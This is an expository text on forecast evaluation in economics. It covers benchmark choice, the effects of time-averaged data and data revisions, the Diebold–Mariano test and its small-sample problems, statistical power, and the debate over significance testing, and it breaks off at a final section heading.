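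A longer list of benchmarks gives the evaluator more to choose from. The four benchmarks in the twelve-year example gave ratios from 0.43 to 0.84, and a developer who calculated all four could choose to publish only the 0.43. Even if several naive forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, one of them will by chance have the largest errors in any particular twelve years, and a developer who selects it afterwards will get a misleadingly low ratio. A critic can instead select the naive forecast that happened to do best, although nobody could have known beforehand which one it would be.

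Evaluators can avoid most of this by choosing the main benchmark before scoring any forecasts, using only the earlier data. For the level of a series, they can check whether the average change is clearly larger than its standard error, and for a growth rate, whether the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon is above or below one half. If the result is unclear, they can name two benchmarks in advance and publish both ratios, even if one is above 1 and the other below.

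If evaluators also publish each benchmark's RMSE, readers can notice when it is implausibly large, such as the 11-point RMSE for the former Soviet republics.

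## When the forecast and the benchmark use different information

A benchmark can follow a sensible rule and have a plausible RMSE, yet be too easy to beat because it uses older data than the forecaster. A ratio below one then reflects the value of the newer data, and anyone else with those data could have obtained it. This happens most often with averaged data. Agencies and central banks often publish oil prices and exchange rates as monthly averages of daily figures, so many researchers have taken "no change" to mean that next month's average will equal this month's. But a forecaster at the end of the month also knows the latest daily price.

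### Two forecasts of next month's average price

Suppose a daily price follows a random walk without drift, its daily steps have a variance of 1, and each month has $n$ trading days. On the last trading day of a month, two people forecast next month's average price. One uses that day's price (the last-price forecast), and the other uses the current month's average (the average-price forecast).

The last-price forecast misses only the steps that happen next month. The step on the first day of next month affects all $n$ of that month's prices, the step on the second day affects $n-1$ of them, and the last step affects only one. The error is therefore

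$$\frac{1}{n}\left[n\,\varepsilon_1 + (n-1)\,\varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n\right]$$

and, because the steps are independent,

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{last price}} = \frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2}{n^2} = \frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n} \approx \frac{n}{3}$$

The average-price forecast misses the same future steps and also part of what has already happened. This month's last step is in only one of the $n$ prices that make up the average, so the average leaves out almost all of it. Adding up these omissions gives a second term of nearly the same size:

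$$\text{MSE}_{\text{average price}} = \frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n} + \frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n} = \frac{2n^2+1}{3n} \approx \frac{2n}{3}$$

Neither person can predict any daily change, but with 21 trading days the last-price forecast has an MSE of 7.5 and the average-price forecast has an MSE of 14.0. The last-price forecast therefore has a relative RMSE of 0.73 against the average-price forecast. This ratio approaches $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, as the number of trading days grows.

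The last-price forecast also gets the direction of change in the monthly average right about three times out of four. If today's price is above this month's average, next month's average will probably be higher than this month's. A 75 per cent success rate would be extraordinary for daily price changes, but here a forecast can achieve it without any ability to predict daily changes.

For a month further ahead, both forecasts also miss every step in the months between. If $h$ is the horizon in months, this adds $(h-1)n$ to both MSEs, and the ratio becomes

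$$\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{last price}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{average price}}} \approx \frac{h - \frac{2}{3}}{h - \frac{1}{3}}$$

The difference between the MSEs is about $n/3$ at every horizon, so it matters less as the errors grow. In *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020), Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden derived the exact version and compared it with American crude oil prices for 1992–2018. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, contains the same comparison for the dollar exchange rates of 83 countries from 2004 to 2022. The table shows the relative RMSE of the last-price forecast against the average-price forecast.

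| Horizon | Random walk, 21 days | Oil price | Exchange rates (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 3 months | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 6 months | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 12 months | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 24 months | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The results for real prices are close to the random walk figures, so anyone who can look up a daily price can get a gain of about a quarter at one month.

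A significance test wouldn't reveal the problem. In the Australian paper, the last-price forecast was significantly more accurate at one month for 96 per cent of the exchange rates. The result is correct, because today's price is a better forecast of next month's average, and an airline budgeting for next month's fuel should use it. But it isn't evidence that anyone can predict how the price will move from today's level.

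Quarterly averages have the same problem. The latest quarter's average, used as the forecast for next quarter, is based on prices that are on average a month and a half old, and the last daily price again has a relative RMSE of about 0.71 against it. Using the latest month's average instead removes part of the delay, and the last daily price then has a relative RMSE of about 0.87.

### Working's correlation

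The statistical point is old. Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, showed that averaging a random walk creates correlation between successive changes. For averages over $n$ days the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{n^2 - 1}{2(2n^2 + 1)}$$

which is close to one quarter for monthly data. A price rise in the middle of March raises the March average relative to February's, and raises April's relative to March's because it is in the whole of April but only half of March.

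A forecaster who sees only monthly averages can therefore beat the average-price forecast too, by predicting that part of the latest change will continue. The gain is much smaller than with the daily price. The best forecast from past averages has an MSE ratio of about 0.93, or a relative RMSE of 0.97.

Researchers have often overlooked Working's result. *In Search of Lost Time Aggregation*, a working paper on household income and spending, revisits a well-known study that estimated a coefficient of 0.05 for the response of households' spending to temporary changes in income. Correcting for time averaging raised the estimate to 0.24. Snudden argues more generally in *Predictability of Aggregated Time Series* that averaged series are predictable by construction and that the usual tests reveal less about the underlying process than economists assume.

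The newer information can also come from a different series. Chen, Rogoff and Rossi reported in 2010 that the exchange rates of commodity exporters predict those countries' commodity prices. Bork, Rovira Kaltwasser and colleagues dispute this in *Exchange Rates do not Predict Commodity Prices* (2023), and Bork had earlier warned that averaging commodity prices can create false predictability. An end-of-month exchange rate would already reflect commodity price news from late in the month, while the month's average price would leave most of that news out, so the exchange rate could appear to predict the next month's average.

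### Oil forecasts against an end-of-month benchmark

In the 2010s, economists reported that they could forecast the monthly average price of oil, adjusted for inflation, better than a no-change forecast. Baumeister and Kilian (2011), in *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, found reductions in MSE of up to 25 per cent one month ahead and 24 per cent three months ahead, both equivalent to a relative RMSE of about 0.87. A forecast equal to the last daily price would be expected to do better one month ahead (0.73) but worse three months ahead (0.94), so the three-month gain looks larger than the timing of the data can explain.

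In *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, Ellwanger and Snudden (2023) compared the published methods with the end-of-month price used as a forecast. One month ahead, every method that had beaten the average-price forecast did worse than the end-of-month price. The end-of-month price was also significantly more accurate than the average-price forecast at horizons up to a year.

In an earlier paper, Benmoussa and colleagues forecast the monthly average price of West Texas Intermediate, the main American crude, using only data available at the time. They first gave each method monthly average prices, as earlier researchers had done, and then repeated the forecasts with end-of-month prices. The table shows MSE ratios against the average-price forecast in both cases.

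| Forecast | Input prices | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last daily price | end of month | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Regression on past prices | averages | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Regression on past prices | end of month | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Futures | averages | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Futures | end of month | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

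The regression on average prices has an MSE ratio of 0.94 one month ahead, close to the 0.93 that Working's correlation would produce in a pure random walk. The same type of regression on end-of-month prices has a ratio of 0.57, but most of the gain comes from the newer price. Against the last daily price, its MSE ratio is 0.57/0.61 = 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant, even though Benmoussa and colleagues tried up to 24 lag lengths and reported the best.

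Only the futures forecasts significantly beat the last daily price, and only one and two years ahead. A futures price is the price that traders agree on today for oil delivered later, so it can contain information about the future that past prices don't. Measured against the last daily price, the futures forecasts made with end-of-month data had relative RMSEs of about 0.94 at one year and 0.90 at two. A difference in timing can't explain these modest gains.

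The three-month gain that Baumeister and Kilian reported also disappeared in the longer sample. A larger model of the type they used, with oil production, inventories and economic activity, had an MSE ratio of 1.00 at three months, even against the average-price forecast.

Two later papers agree. Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025), in *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, re-examined newer models of this kind and found no significant improvement over the end-of-month price at horizons under a year. They also found that the average-price benchmark distorted significance tests at horizons of up to 18 months, even though the ratios are close to one by then. Conlon, Cotter and Eyiah-Donkor (2023) compared forecasts of monthly average and end-of-month oil prices. Their combined forecasts of the monthly average significantly beat the no-change forecast at every horizon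 up to 24 months. For end-of-month prices, where the no-change forecast is up to date, the gains disappeared at almost all horizons.

### Exchange rates and other commodities

In the Australian paper's survey of the exchange-rate literature, all 37 entries for forecasts of monthly, quarterly or annual averages compared them with the previous average, and none with the latest daily rate. Most studies of end-of-period rates don't have this problem. The use of the previous average goes back to Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff, whose 1983 papers made the random walk the standard benchmark for exchange rates. They used end-of-month data for rates between two currencies but had only averages for effective exchange rates, which measure a currency against a weighted basket of others.

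The researchers then tested simple models that used daily or end-of-month data. One month ahead, these models significantly beat the average-price forecast for 74 to 80 per cent of the 83 dollar exchange rates. They significantly beat the last daily rate for only 3 to 4 per cent, about what chance would produce.

The result was different for effective exchange rates. For inflation-adjusted rates, the models significantly beat the last daily rate for 41 to 56 per cent of countries. The last daily rate was also only 3 per cent better than the monthly average at forecasting next month's average, compared with the 27 per cent expected if rates followed a random walk. These rates therefore seem to have some genuine predictability, and the stricter benchmark was needed to show it.

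Futures prices also forecast other commodities fairly well when their timing matches the benchmark's. Farag, Snudden and Upton (2024), in *Can Futures Prices Predict the Real Price of Primary Commodities?*, studied 17 commodities and found that futures beat the end-of-period no-change forecast for most of them. They attribute earlier mixed results partly to the timing of the futures prices and benchmark data.

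Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026), in *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, took both futures and spot prices (prices for immediate delivery) from the last trading day of each month. They covered 12 commodities from 2005 onwards and excluded cases where the two prices were within 5 per cent of each other. The median relative RMSE against a no-change forecast was 0.70 when the futures price was at least 15 per cent below the spot price, and 0.74 when it was at least 15 per cent above. For gaps of 5 to 15 per cent, the medians were 0.97 below the spot price and 0.96 above it. Wheat was an exception, with a ratio as high as 2.47 for three-month contracts.

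Another of Haag and colleagues' benchmarks had the opposite problem. It assumes that price changes partly reverse, and they estimated the size of the reversal from the whole sample, including prices from after each forecast. They acknowledge that this gives the benchmark an advantage. Futures still had median ratios of 0.74 and 0.86 against it when the gap was large. For smaller gaps the medians were 0.99 and 0.98, but they might have been lower against a benchmark without that advantage.

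### Forecasts for a year that is partly over

Annual growth usually compares the average level of output in one year with the average in the year before. It is therefore also a change between two averages, and forecasters know part of it before the year begins. In terms of quarterly growth rates $g$, with a prime for the previous year, annual growth is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{4}g'_{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}g'_{3} + \tfrac{3}{4}g'_{4} + g_{1} + \tfrac{3}{4}g_{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}g_{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}g_{4}$$

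Suppose quarterly growth rates are uncorrelated and equally variable. A forecaster with no skill puts the published quarters into this formula and assumes average growth for the remaining quarters. The table compares this forecaster with a benchmark that predicts average growth for the whole year.

| Latest quarter published | Share of the variance already known | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Third, previous year | 11% | 0.94 |
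| Fourth, previous year | 32% | 0.83 |
| First, current year | 68% | 0.56 |
| Second, current year | 89% | 0.34 |
| Third, current year | 98% | 0.15 |

This could change the interpretation of the twelve-year example. The model's forecasts were made at the end of the previous year, and its relative RMSE is 0.84. If the growth rates compare annual averages and the model's developer already had fourth-quarter data, arithmetic alone would be expected to give a relative RMSE of 0.83. But fourth-quarter figures normally come out after the year has ended, and without them the arithmetic gives 0.94.

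The same applies to the IMF's autumn forecasts of current-year world growth, whose MSE ratio of 0.05 corresponds to a relative RMSE of 0.22. The appropriate comparison is with about 0.34, not 1. The IMF still did better, perhaps because it also had monthly data or because quarterly growth rates are correlated.

Inflation forecasts show that a gain over a benchmark can be limited to the current period. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of American economists, with two naive forecasts, the latest inflation rate and the median of the last 20 quarterly rates. The median survey forecast was better than the latest rate at every horizon. It was also much better than the 20-quarter median for the current quarter, when forecasters may already have seen some monthly prices, but its MAE was about the same as the 20-quarter median's from two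 to five quarters ahead.

### Revised figures and publication delays

Agencies revise many economic figures after first publishing them. Garratt, Vahey and Zhang (2018) define a vintage as the historical series that forecasters could observe at a specific date, and their oil-market database contains 319 vintages. An evaluator who downloads today's version of a series has data that no forecaster had at the time.

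A benchmark computed from revised data can make a forecaster look worse than a naive rule, even if the forecaster followed that rule. Suppose output is a random walk with annual shocks of 2 per cent, and later revisions change each year's first published level by a typical 1 per cent in either direction. A forecaster who repeats the published level misses both the shock and the revision, for an RMSE of $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} = 2.24$ per cent. If the evaluator computes the no-change benchmark from the revised level, its RMSE is 2 per cent, so the forecaster's relative RMSE is 1.12.

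Publication delays can favour the forecaster instead, if the benchmark uses a delayed official figure while the forecaster uses faster data. For example, there is no daily series for the cost of oil to American refineries. Benmoussa and colleagues estimated an end-of-month value by adjusting the previous month's cost for the change in the daily crude price since then. Using this estimate instead of the monthly average reduced the MSE one month ahead by about 30 per cent.

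Most countries publish consumer prices a month or more late. For each forecast date, the Australian researchers therefore used only the price data likely to have been available, and filled in the missing months by assuming that inflation would stay at its latest known rate. They did this for both the benchmarks and the models.

The evaluator also has to choose which data vintage to treat as the outcome. If a revision is unrelated to either forecast, using the revised figure adds the same amount to both MSEs and moves the ratio towards one. In the twelve-year example, revisions with a variance of 1 would on average raise the model's MSE from 2.67 to 3.67 and the benchmark's from 3.75 to 4.75. The relative RMSE would rise from 0.84 to 0.88, although neither forecast has changed. Baumeister and Kilian found that revisions to oil-market data are mostly of this type, meaning that earlier data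 don't predict them.

The right outcome to score forecasts against depends on what the forecasters were trying to predict. A trader who profits from predicting the first announcement of GDP needs forecasts scored against that announcement, while a finance ministry planning its tax revenue may prefer a later estimate. The Australian researchers scored forecasts of effective exchange rates using the trade weights known on the forecast date, because policymakers don't usually try to predict changes in the weights.

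### How to match the information

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

1. Record the date of each forecast. For every relevant series, list the latest figure that anyone could have looked up on that date, including daily figures.
2. Apply the naive rule to the most frequent data available, then average the result to match the target. If a daily price is close to a random walk, the benchmark for any future monthly average is the last daily price. If the period has already begun, keep the published part and apply the rule only to the rest.
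3. Take the benchmark's inputs, including any estimated drift or other coefficient, from the vintage available on the forecast date, and fit the forecasting model on the same vintage.
4. Choose the outcome vintage before scoring, and use it for both forecasts.

Readers usually can't recompute the benchmark behind published results, but they can roughly correct the reported ratio. If a paper reports a relative RMSE against last month's average, they can divide it by the random walk figure for that horizon to estimate the ratio against the last daily price. A reported ratio of 0.90 becomes 0.90/0.73 = 1.23 at one month and 0.90/0.94 = 0.96 at three months. The correction is too severe for series that don't behave like random walks, such as effective exchange rates.

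## Testing whether a ratio below one is more than chance

Even when the benchmark is sensible and uses the same information as the forecast, a ratio below one can be due to luck. The model in the twelve-year example has a relative RMSE of 0.84, but another twelve years from the same economy would have given a different figure, possibly one above 1. The ratio is an estimate of the model's long-run relative RMSE, and an estimate from twelve cases has a large sampling error. Economists usually check whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995.

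### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test uses the loss differential, which is the benchmark's squared error minus the forecaster's in each period:

$$d_t = (e^*_t)^2 - e_t^2$$

The null hypothesis is that the expected value of $d_t$ is zero, so that both forecasters are equally accurate in the long run. The test checks whether the average of $d_t$ is further from zero than its own variability would explain. For the twelve-year example it goes as follows:

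1. Subtract the model's squared errors from the benchmark's. The loss differentials for years 1 to 12 are 0, −3, 3, 0, −3, 0, 0, 16, 0, −3, 3 and 0.
2. Take the mean, $\bar{d} = 13/12 = 1.08$. This is also the difference between the two MSEs, 3.75 and 2.67.
3. Compute the variance of the differentials around their mean, which is 23.9. The standard error of the mean is $\sqrt{23.9/12} = 1.41$.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is 1.08/1.41 = 0.77.

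In large samples the statistic follows a standard normal distribution if the null hypothesis is true, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. In small samples this version rejects too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction that multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

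and takes critical values from Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With twelve forecasts one year ahead, the factor is $\sqrt{11/12} = 0.96$ and the statistic falls to 0.73. The two-sided p-value is about 0.48. If the two forecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, would turn up in almost half of all twelve-year periods. A 16 per cent lower RMSE is therefore compatible with no difference at all.

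With the same standard error, the mean differential would have had to be about 3.2 to be significant. The benchmark's MSE is 3.75, so the model would have needed an MSE of about 0.5 and a relative RMSE of 0.37.

The test works with any measure of loss. With absolute errors, the corrected statistic for the example is 0.32 and the p-value is about 0.75, which is consistent with the relative MAE of 0.95.

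The statistic depends on how consistent the gain is as well as how large it is. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) interprets it as a risk-adjusted gain, since two models with the same reduction in RMSE can have very different statistics if one gains a little in most periods and the other gains a lot in a few. The denominator also counts unusually good periods as risk. In the example, the 16 in year 8 raises the mean but also accounts for most of the standard error.

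The test takes the forecasts as given, however they were produced, so it also works for surveys and expert judgement. If the forecaster has estimated a model that contains the benchmark as a special case, the usual critical values can be badly wrong. The next section covers the tests for that case.

### How low a ratio has to be

An older shortcut is to compare the MSE ratio with a table of the F-distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent variances. But the two sets of forecast errors are rarely independent, because an unexpected recession causes large errors in both the forecast and the benchmark. In the twelve-year example their correlation is 0.9. A high correlation makes a given ratio more convincing, because the shared part of the errors cancels in the comparison.

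Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated a million pairs of error series for each of many combinations of correlation and sample length, and recorded the variance ratio that 5 per cent of the pairs exceeded by chance. The table gives those ratios as relative RMSEs, for normal errors that are unbiased and uncorrelated over time. A relative RMSE is significant in a one-sided test if it is at or below the figure shown.

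| Correlation between the two errors | 10 forecasts | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (F-distribution) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a relative RMSE of 0.84 would be just significant for 20 forecasts, but for 10 it would have to be 0.77. If errors persist from one period to the next, the ratio must be lower still to be significant. When both error series have an autocorrelation of 0.9, the threshold for 20 forecasts falls from 0.84 to 0.70.

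Ashley also tested quarterly forecasts of growth in the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1975 to 1998. A simple time-series model cut the MSE by 8 per cent against a constant-growth forecast and by 16 per cent against a zero-growth forecast, or relative RMSEs of 0.96 and 0.92. The Diebold–Mariano p-values were 0.22 and 0.06, so even 96 quarters were not quite enough to establish the 16 per cent cut at the 5 per cent level. Ashley concluded that a 20 per cent cut typically takes more than 100 forecasts to establish.

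### Forecasts more than one period ahead

Suppose someone forecasts the price level twelve months ahead, every month. The January and February forecasts share eleven of their twelve months, and both miss any shock that arrives from March through the following January. If one is far too low, the other probably is as well. Because of this overlap, even an optimal forecast $h$ periods ahead has errors that can be correlated up to $h-1$ periods apart, but no further.

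The loss differentials are then correlated too, and the simple standard error is too small. Diebold and Mariano replaced the variance with the long-run variance, which adds the autocovariances:

$$\hat{\omega}^2 = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_j$$

Here $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the ordinary variance of the differentials and $\hat{\gamma}_j$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ periods apart. The standard error becomes $\hat{\omega}/\sqrt{n}$. This correction is still common. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning models with a Phillips curve on 204 to 208 observations, corrects for correlation up to lag $h-1$ and also applies the small-sample factor.

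The effect on the standard error can be large. If the series is a random walk and each forecaster's errors are sums of twelve monthly shocks with equal variance, differentials $j$ months apart have a correlation of $((12-j)/12)^2$. The long-run variance is then about 8 times the ordinary variance, so 240 monthly forecasts contain about as much evidence as 30 independent ones.

The formula can also give a negative estimate, which has no real square root. The true long-run variance can't be negative, but the estimated autocovariances can be, and the formula stops adding them at an arbitrary lag. The sum over every possible lag would be exactly zero in any sample, because deviations from the sample mean always add up to zero. A sum that stops earlier can be positive or negative.

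The twelve differentials in the example show this. Suppose that the same numbers had come from forecasts made $h$ years ahead:

| Horizon | Estimated long-run variance | Diebold–Mariano statistic | After small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23.9 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 2 years | 18.4 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 3 years | 6.1 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 3.00 | 1.87 |
| 7 years | −0.6 | undefined | undefined |

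The forecasts are the same in every row, and only the number of autocovariances in the formula changes. At five years the uncorrected statistic is 3.00, which would normally be strong evidence of skill, but its apparent significance comes entirely from a variance estimate that is far too small. The correction lowers the statistic to 1.87, which is not significant with eleven degrees of freedom.

Diebold and Mariano knew that the long-run variance estimate in their test could be negative, but expected this to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that it is common in short samples with long horizons. In their simulations of forecasts six periods ahead, the estimate was negative about 20 per cent of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40 per cent of the time with 8, but rarely with 64.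 They list four published studies that used the test with fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more, and two others that reported negative estimates.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the result automatically significant. With eight forecasts at horizon six, this rule would find a significant difference at least 40 per cent of the time when there was none. Never rejecting in such cases avoids these false findings but can miss real differences. Other estimators can't be negative, for example because they give less weight to longer lags. Of the methods that Harvey and colleagues compared, a 2016 test by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone performed best at horizons beyond one period. It estimates the long-run variance from the slow cycles in the differentials and uses larger critical values when it averages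 over fewer cycles.

### Poor benchmarks and persistent differentials

The correction for overlap assumes that the correlation disappears after $h-1$ periods. This is reasonable for a good forecaster's errors, but the differential also contains the benchmark's errors, and a naive benchmark can be wrong in the same direction for years. If a benchmark always predicts 2 per cent inflation and inflation stays near 1 per cent for five years, the benchmark loses to a good forecaster by a similar amount in each of the twenty quarters, so the twenty differentials are closer to one independent observation than to twenty.

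Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, studied how this affects the test. They simulated an outcome that depends on a constant and a predictor. One forecast used only the predictor, and the other used only the constant, as a naive benchmark would. The persistence parameter in the table is the predictor's correlation with its own previous value. The figures are for 50 forecasts, a 5 per cent significance level and a version of the test that corrects for only a little autocorrelation.

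| Persistence of the predictor | Rejections when the forecasts are equally accurate | Rejections when one is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 58.3% |
| 0.75 | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| 0.85 | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| 0.95 | 55.6% | 53.0% |

A good test would have about 5 per cent in the middle column and a high number on the right. As persistence rises, the test first loses power to detect a real difference. This is partly because a more persistent predictor also varies more in this set-up, which makes the same gap between the MSEs smaller relative to the noise. At a persistence of 0.85, the test rejects about as often when the forecasts are equally accurate as when they aren't, so its result contains almost no information. At 0.95, it rejects more than half the time in both cases.

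Correcting for more autocorrelation helps only partly. When Coroneo and Iacone used the widest correction in this family of tests, the false rejection rate at a persistence of 0.95 fell from 56 to 28 per cent, but power with no persistence also fell, from 89 to 65 per cent.

A forecaster's real gain over a poor benchmark can be harder to establish than its gain over a good one. A poor benchmark raises the mean loss differential, but if its errors are persistent, it can raise the standard error proportionally more.

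Their data on euro-area inflation are an example. From 2010 to 2020 (44 quarters), they compared an autoregression, which predicts inflation from its latest value, with the average of the past ten years and with a constant 2 per cent, the inflation target. Two quarters ahead, the autoregression's relative RMSE was 0.59 against the ten-year average and 0.50 against the target. The differentials were highly persistent, with a correlation of about 0.83 from one quarter to the next. Against the ten-year average, four of nine versions of the Diebold–Mariano test were significant at the 5 per cent level. Those four corrected for the least autocorrelation, so they were the most likely to reject falsely.

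An RMSE 41 per cent lower than the benchmark's is probably a real gain for these eleven years. But with so few independent episodes of high or low inflation, the test can't show how far the gain would carry over to another decade. Analysts should compute the autocorrelation of the loss differential before reporting the test. Coroneo and Iacone also suggest a unit root test, which checks whether a series behaves like a random walk. If the autocorrelation is high, a stronger benchmark is more useful than another version of the test.

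A related problem arises when the expected differential drifts during the evaluation period. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that this drift inflates the standard test's estimate of the noise. The test then rejects too rarely when the average difference is zero, and it can miss real differences.

The normal approximation can also fail if the result depends on a handful of events. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) studies interval forecasts, which give a range that the outcome should rarely leave. As long as few outcomes have fallen outside the ranges, the differential mostly reflects which range is narrower, and the test tends to favour the narrower one. In one simulation with 250 forecasts, the test favoured the narrower range in 12 per cent of samples, although the data were insufficient to show which forecast was better.

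### How many forecasts a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Suppose both forecasters' errors are normal, unbiased and independent over time. Let the benchmark's error variance be 1, the true relative RMSE be $r$, and the correlation between the two errors be $\rho$. The loss differential then has

$$E(d_t) = 1 - r^2, \qquad \text{Var}(d_t) = 2\left(1 + r^4 - 2\rho^2 r^2\right)$$

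For 80 per cent power in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the mean has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. The number of forecasts needed is therefore

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times \text{Var}(d_t)}{\left[E(d_t)\right]^2}$$

For $r = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the mean is 0.0975 and the variance is 0.705, so the test needs about 580 forecasts. The table shows other cases.

| True relative RMSE | $\rho$ = 0.5 | $\rho$ = 0.9 | $\rho$ = 0.95 |
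|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2,250 | 580 | 310 |
| 0.90 | 540 | 150 | 84 |
| 0.84 | 210 | 64 | 41 |

A correlation of 0.95 is a natural value for the first row. If a forecaster uses all the information in the benchmark and uses it well, the forecaster's error is unrelated to either forecast, and the correlation between the two errors equals the relative RMSE. Even then, a 5 per cent cut in RMSE takes about 310 forecasts to detect, or 77 years of quarterly data. Overlapping forecasts require many more. In the earlier example of monthly forecasts a year ahead, the requirement would rise from 580 months to about 4,700.

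If the true relative RMSE in the twelve-year example is 0.84, a test on twelve forecasts would give a significant result only about one time in five. A model considerably better than its benchmark would therefore often produce a p-value like the 0.48 seen here.

For smaller gains, a non-significant result in a short sample provides almost no evidence about whether the gain is real. With 40 forecasts, a correlation of 0.9 and a true relative RMSE of 0.95, the test fails to reject equal accuracy 89 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when the forecasters are equally accurate.

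Low power also distorts the significant results. With 40 forecasts and a correlation of 0.9, Ashley's threshold is a relative RMSE of 0.89. A forecaster whose true ratio is 0.95 can get a significant result only when luck pushes the estimate to 0.89 or lower. If journals and developers mostly publish significant results, the published ratios from short samples will exaggerate the gains.

A non-significant result means more when the sample is long. Sitaula and Opitz applied the test to averages of their neural networks' forecasts of the S&P 500. The no-change forecast still had the lower error over the 966 days, but the statistics were only 1.35 and 1.15, and they concluded that their data lacked the power to show a meaningful difference. That seems too pessimistic. If the errors were normal and independent from day to day, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two forecasts' errors, the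 test would detect a 3 per cent difference in RMSE four times out of five. Share prices have calm and turbulent spells, so the real power is lower, but the test would probably have detected a large difference in either direction.

### Kunst's objection to testing

In *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, Kunst (2003) argued that hypothesis tests like these are the wrong tool for deciding which forecasting method to use. A test protects the null hypothesis, so the forecaster keeps the benchmark unless the evidence against it is strong. This protection is unjustified when the more sophisticated method takes little more effort to run, as is often the case. The test also creates a "demilitarized zone" in which it can't rank the methods, although the forecaster still has to use one of them.

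Kunst also considers the null hypothesis of equal expected loss implausible. Two simple models of a complicated economy are wrong in different ways, so their expected losses would be exactly equal only by a remarkable coincidence.

The main argument against adding a significance test is that it penalises complexity a second time. An out-of-sample comparison already does so, because a model with too many parameters estimates them badly and forecasts worse. The comparison therefore works much like an information criterion, a score that balances a model's fit against its number of parameters. Costantini and Kunst (2011), in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, illustrate the size of the effect with the Akaike criterion, which on its own wrongly chooses a larger model about 14 per cent of the time. Also requiring an independent 5 per cent test would cut that rate to 0.7 per cent.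 In practice the two decisions are related, so the bias towards the simpler model is smaller, but it remains.

Simulation evidence is mixed. Costantini and Kunst generated series of 100 and 200 observations, compared two models on the second half of each, and then forecast the last observation with the chosen model. They chose either by lower MSE alone or by lower MSE plus a significant Diebold–Mariano test.

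- When one model contained the other, requiring significance made the forecasts worse for almost all the parameter values they tried.
- When neither contained the other, requiring significance gave better forecasts in 34 of 48 designs with 100 observations, and worse ones in 10. With 200 observations it was better in 25 and worse in 12.
- For data from a model of American output that switches between regimes, the test made almost no difference. With 100 observations, it improved the last forecast in 123 of 1,000 series and worsened it in 122.
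- For data that imitated British inflation, the test raised the MSE from 0.178 to 0.187 with 100 observations, and from 0.180 to 0.182 with 200.

Costantini and Kunst (2021), in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, repeated the exercise with more tests and again found some gains in small samples. But the evidence against testing was stronger overall, and choosing by out-of-sample accuracy alone worked best in many cases. The small-sample gains arise because requiring significance favors the simpler method, which helps when there are too few data to estimate the complicated one properly.

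Kunst's argument is convincing for a forecaster who has to choose a method. Suppose a finance ministry must use either the model in the twelve-year example or a constant forecast of 3 per cent, and both cost the same. The model has the lower MSE, so the ministry has no reason to wait for a p-value below 0.05 before choosing it. If the two are equally accurate, choosing the model does no harm. A ministry with good reasons to prefer the simple forecast, such as a long record elsewhere or the cost of maintaining the model, can weigh them directly, since a 5 per cent threshold doesn't represent any of them.

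But when a developer claims that a model has forecasting skill, it is reasonable to require strong evidence that it beats the benchmark. Readers may pay for the forecasts or build on the method, so a false claim wastes their money and time, and they can't see how many other models the developer tried. The null hypothesis is also more plausible in some of these cases. For example, economists have good theoretical reasons to expect that nobody can do much better than a no-change forecast of a share price. For the twelve-year example, the correct statement is that the model did better over these years and that the difference could easily be chance.

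### An interval for the ratio

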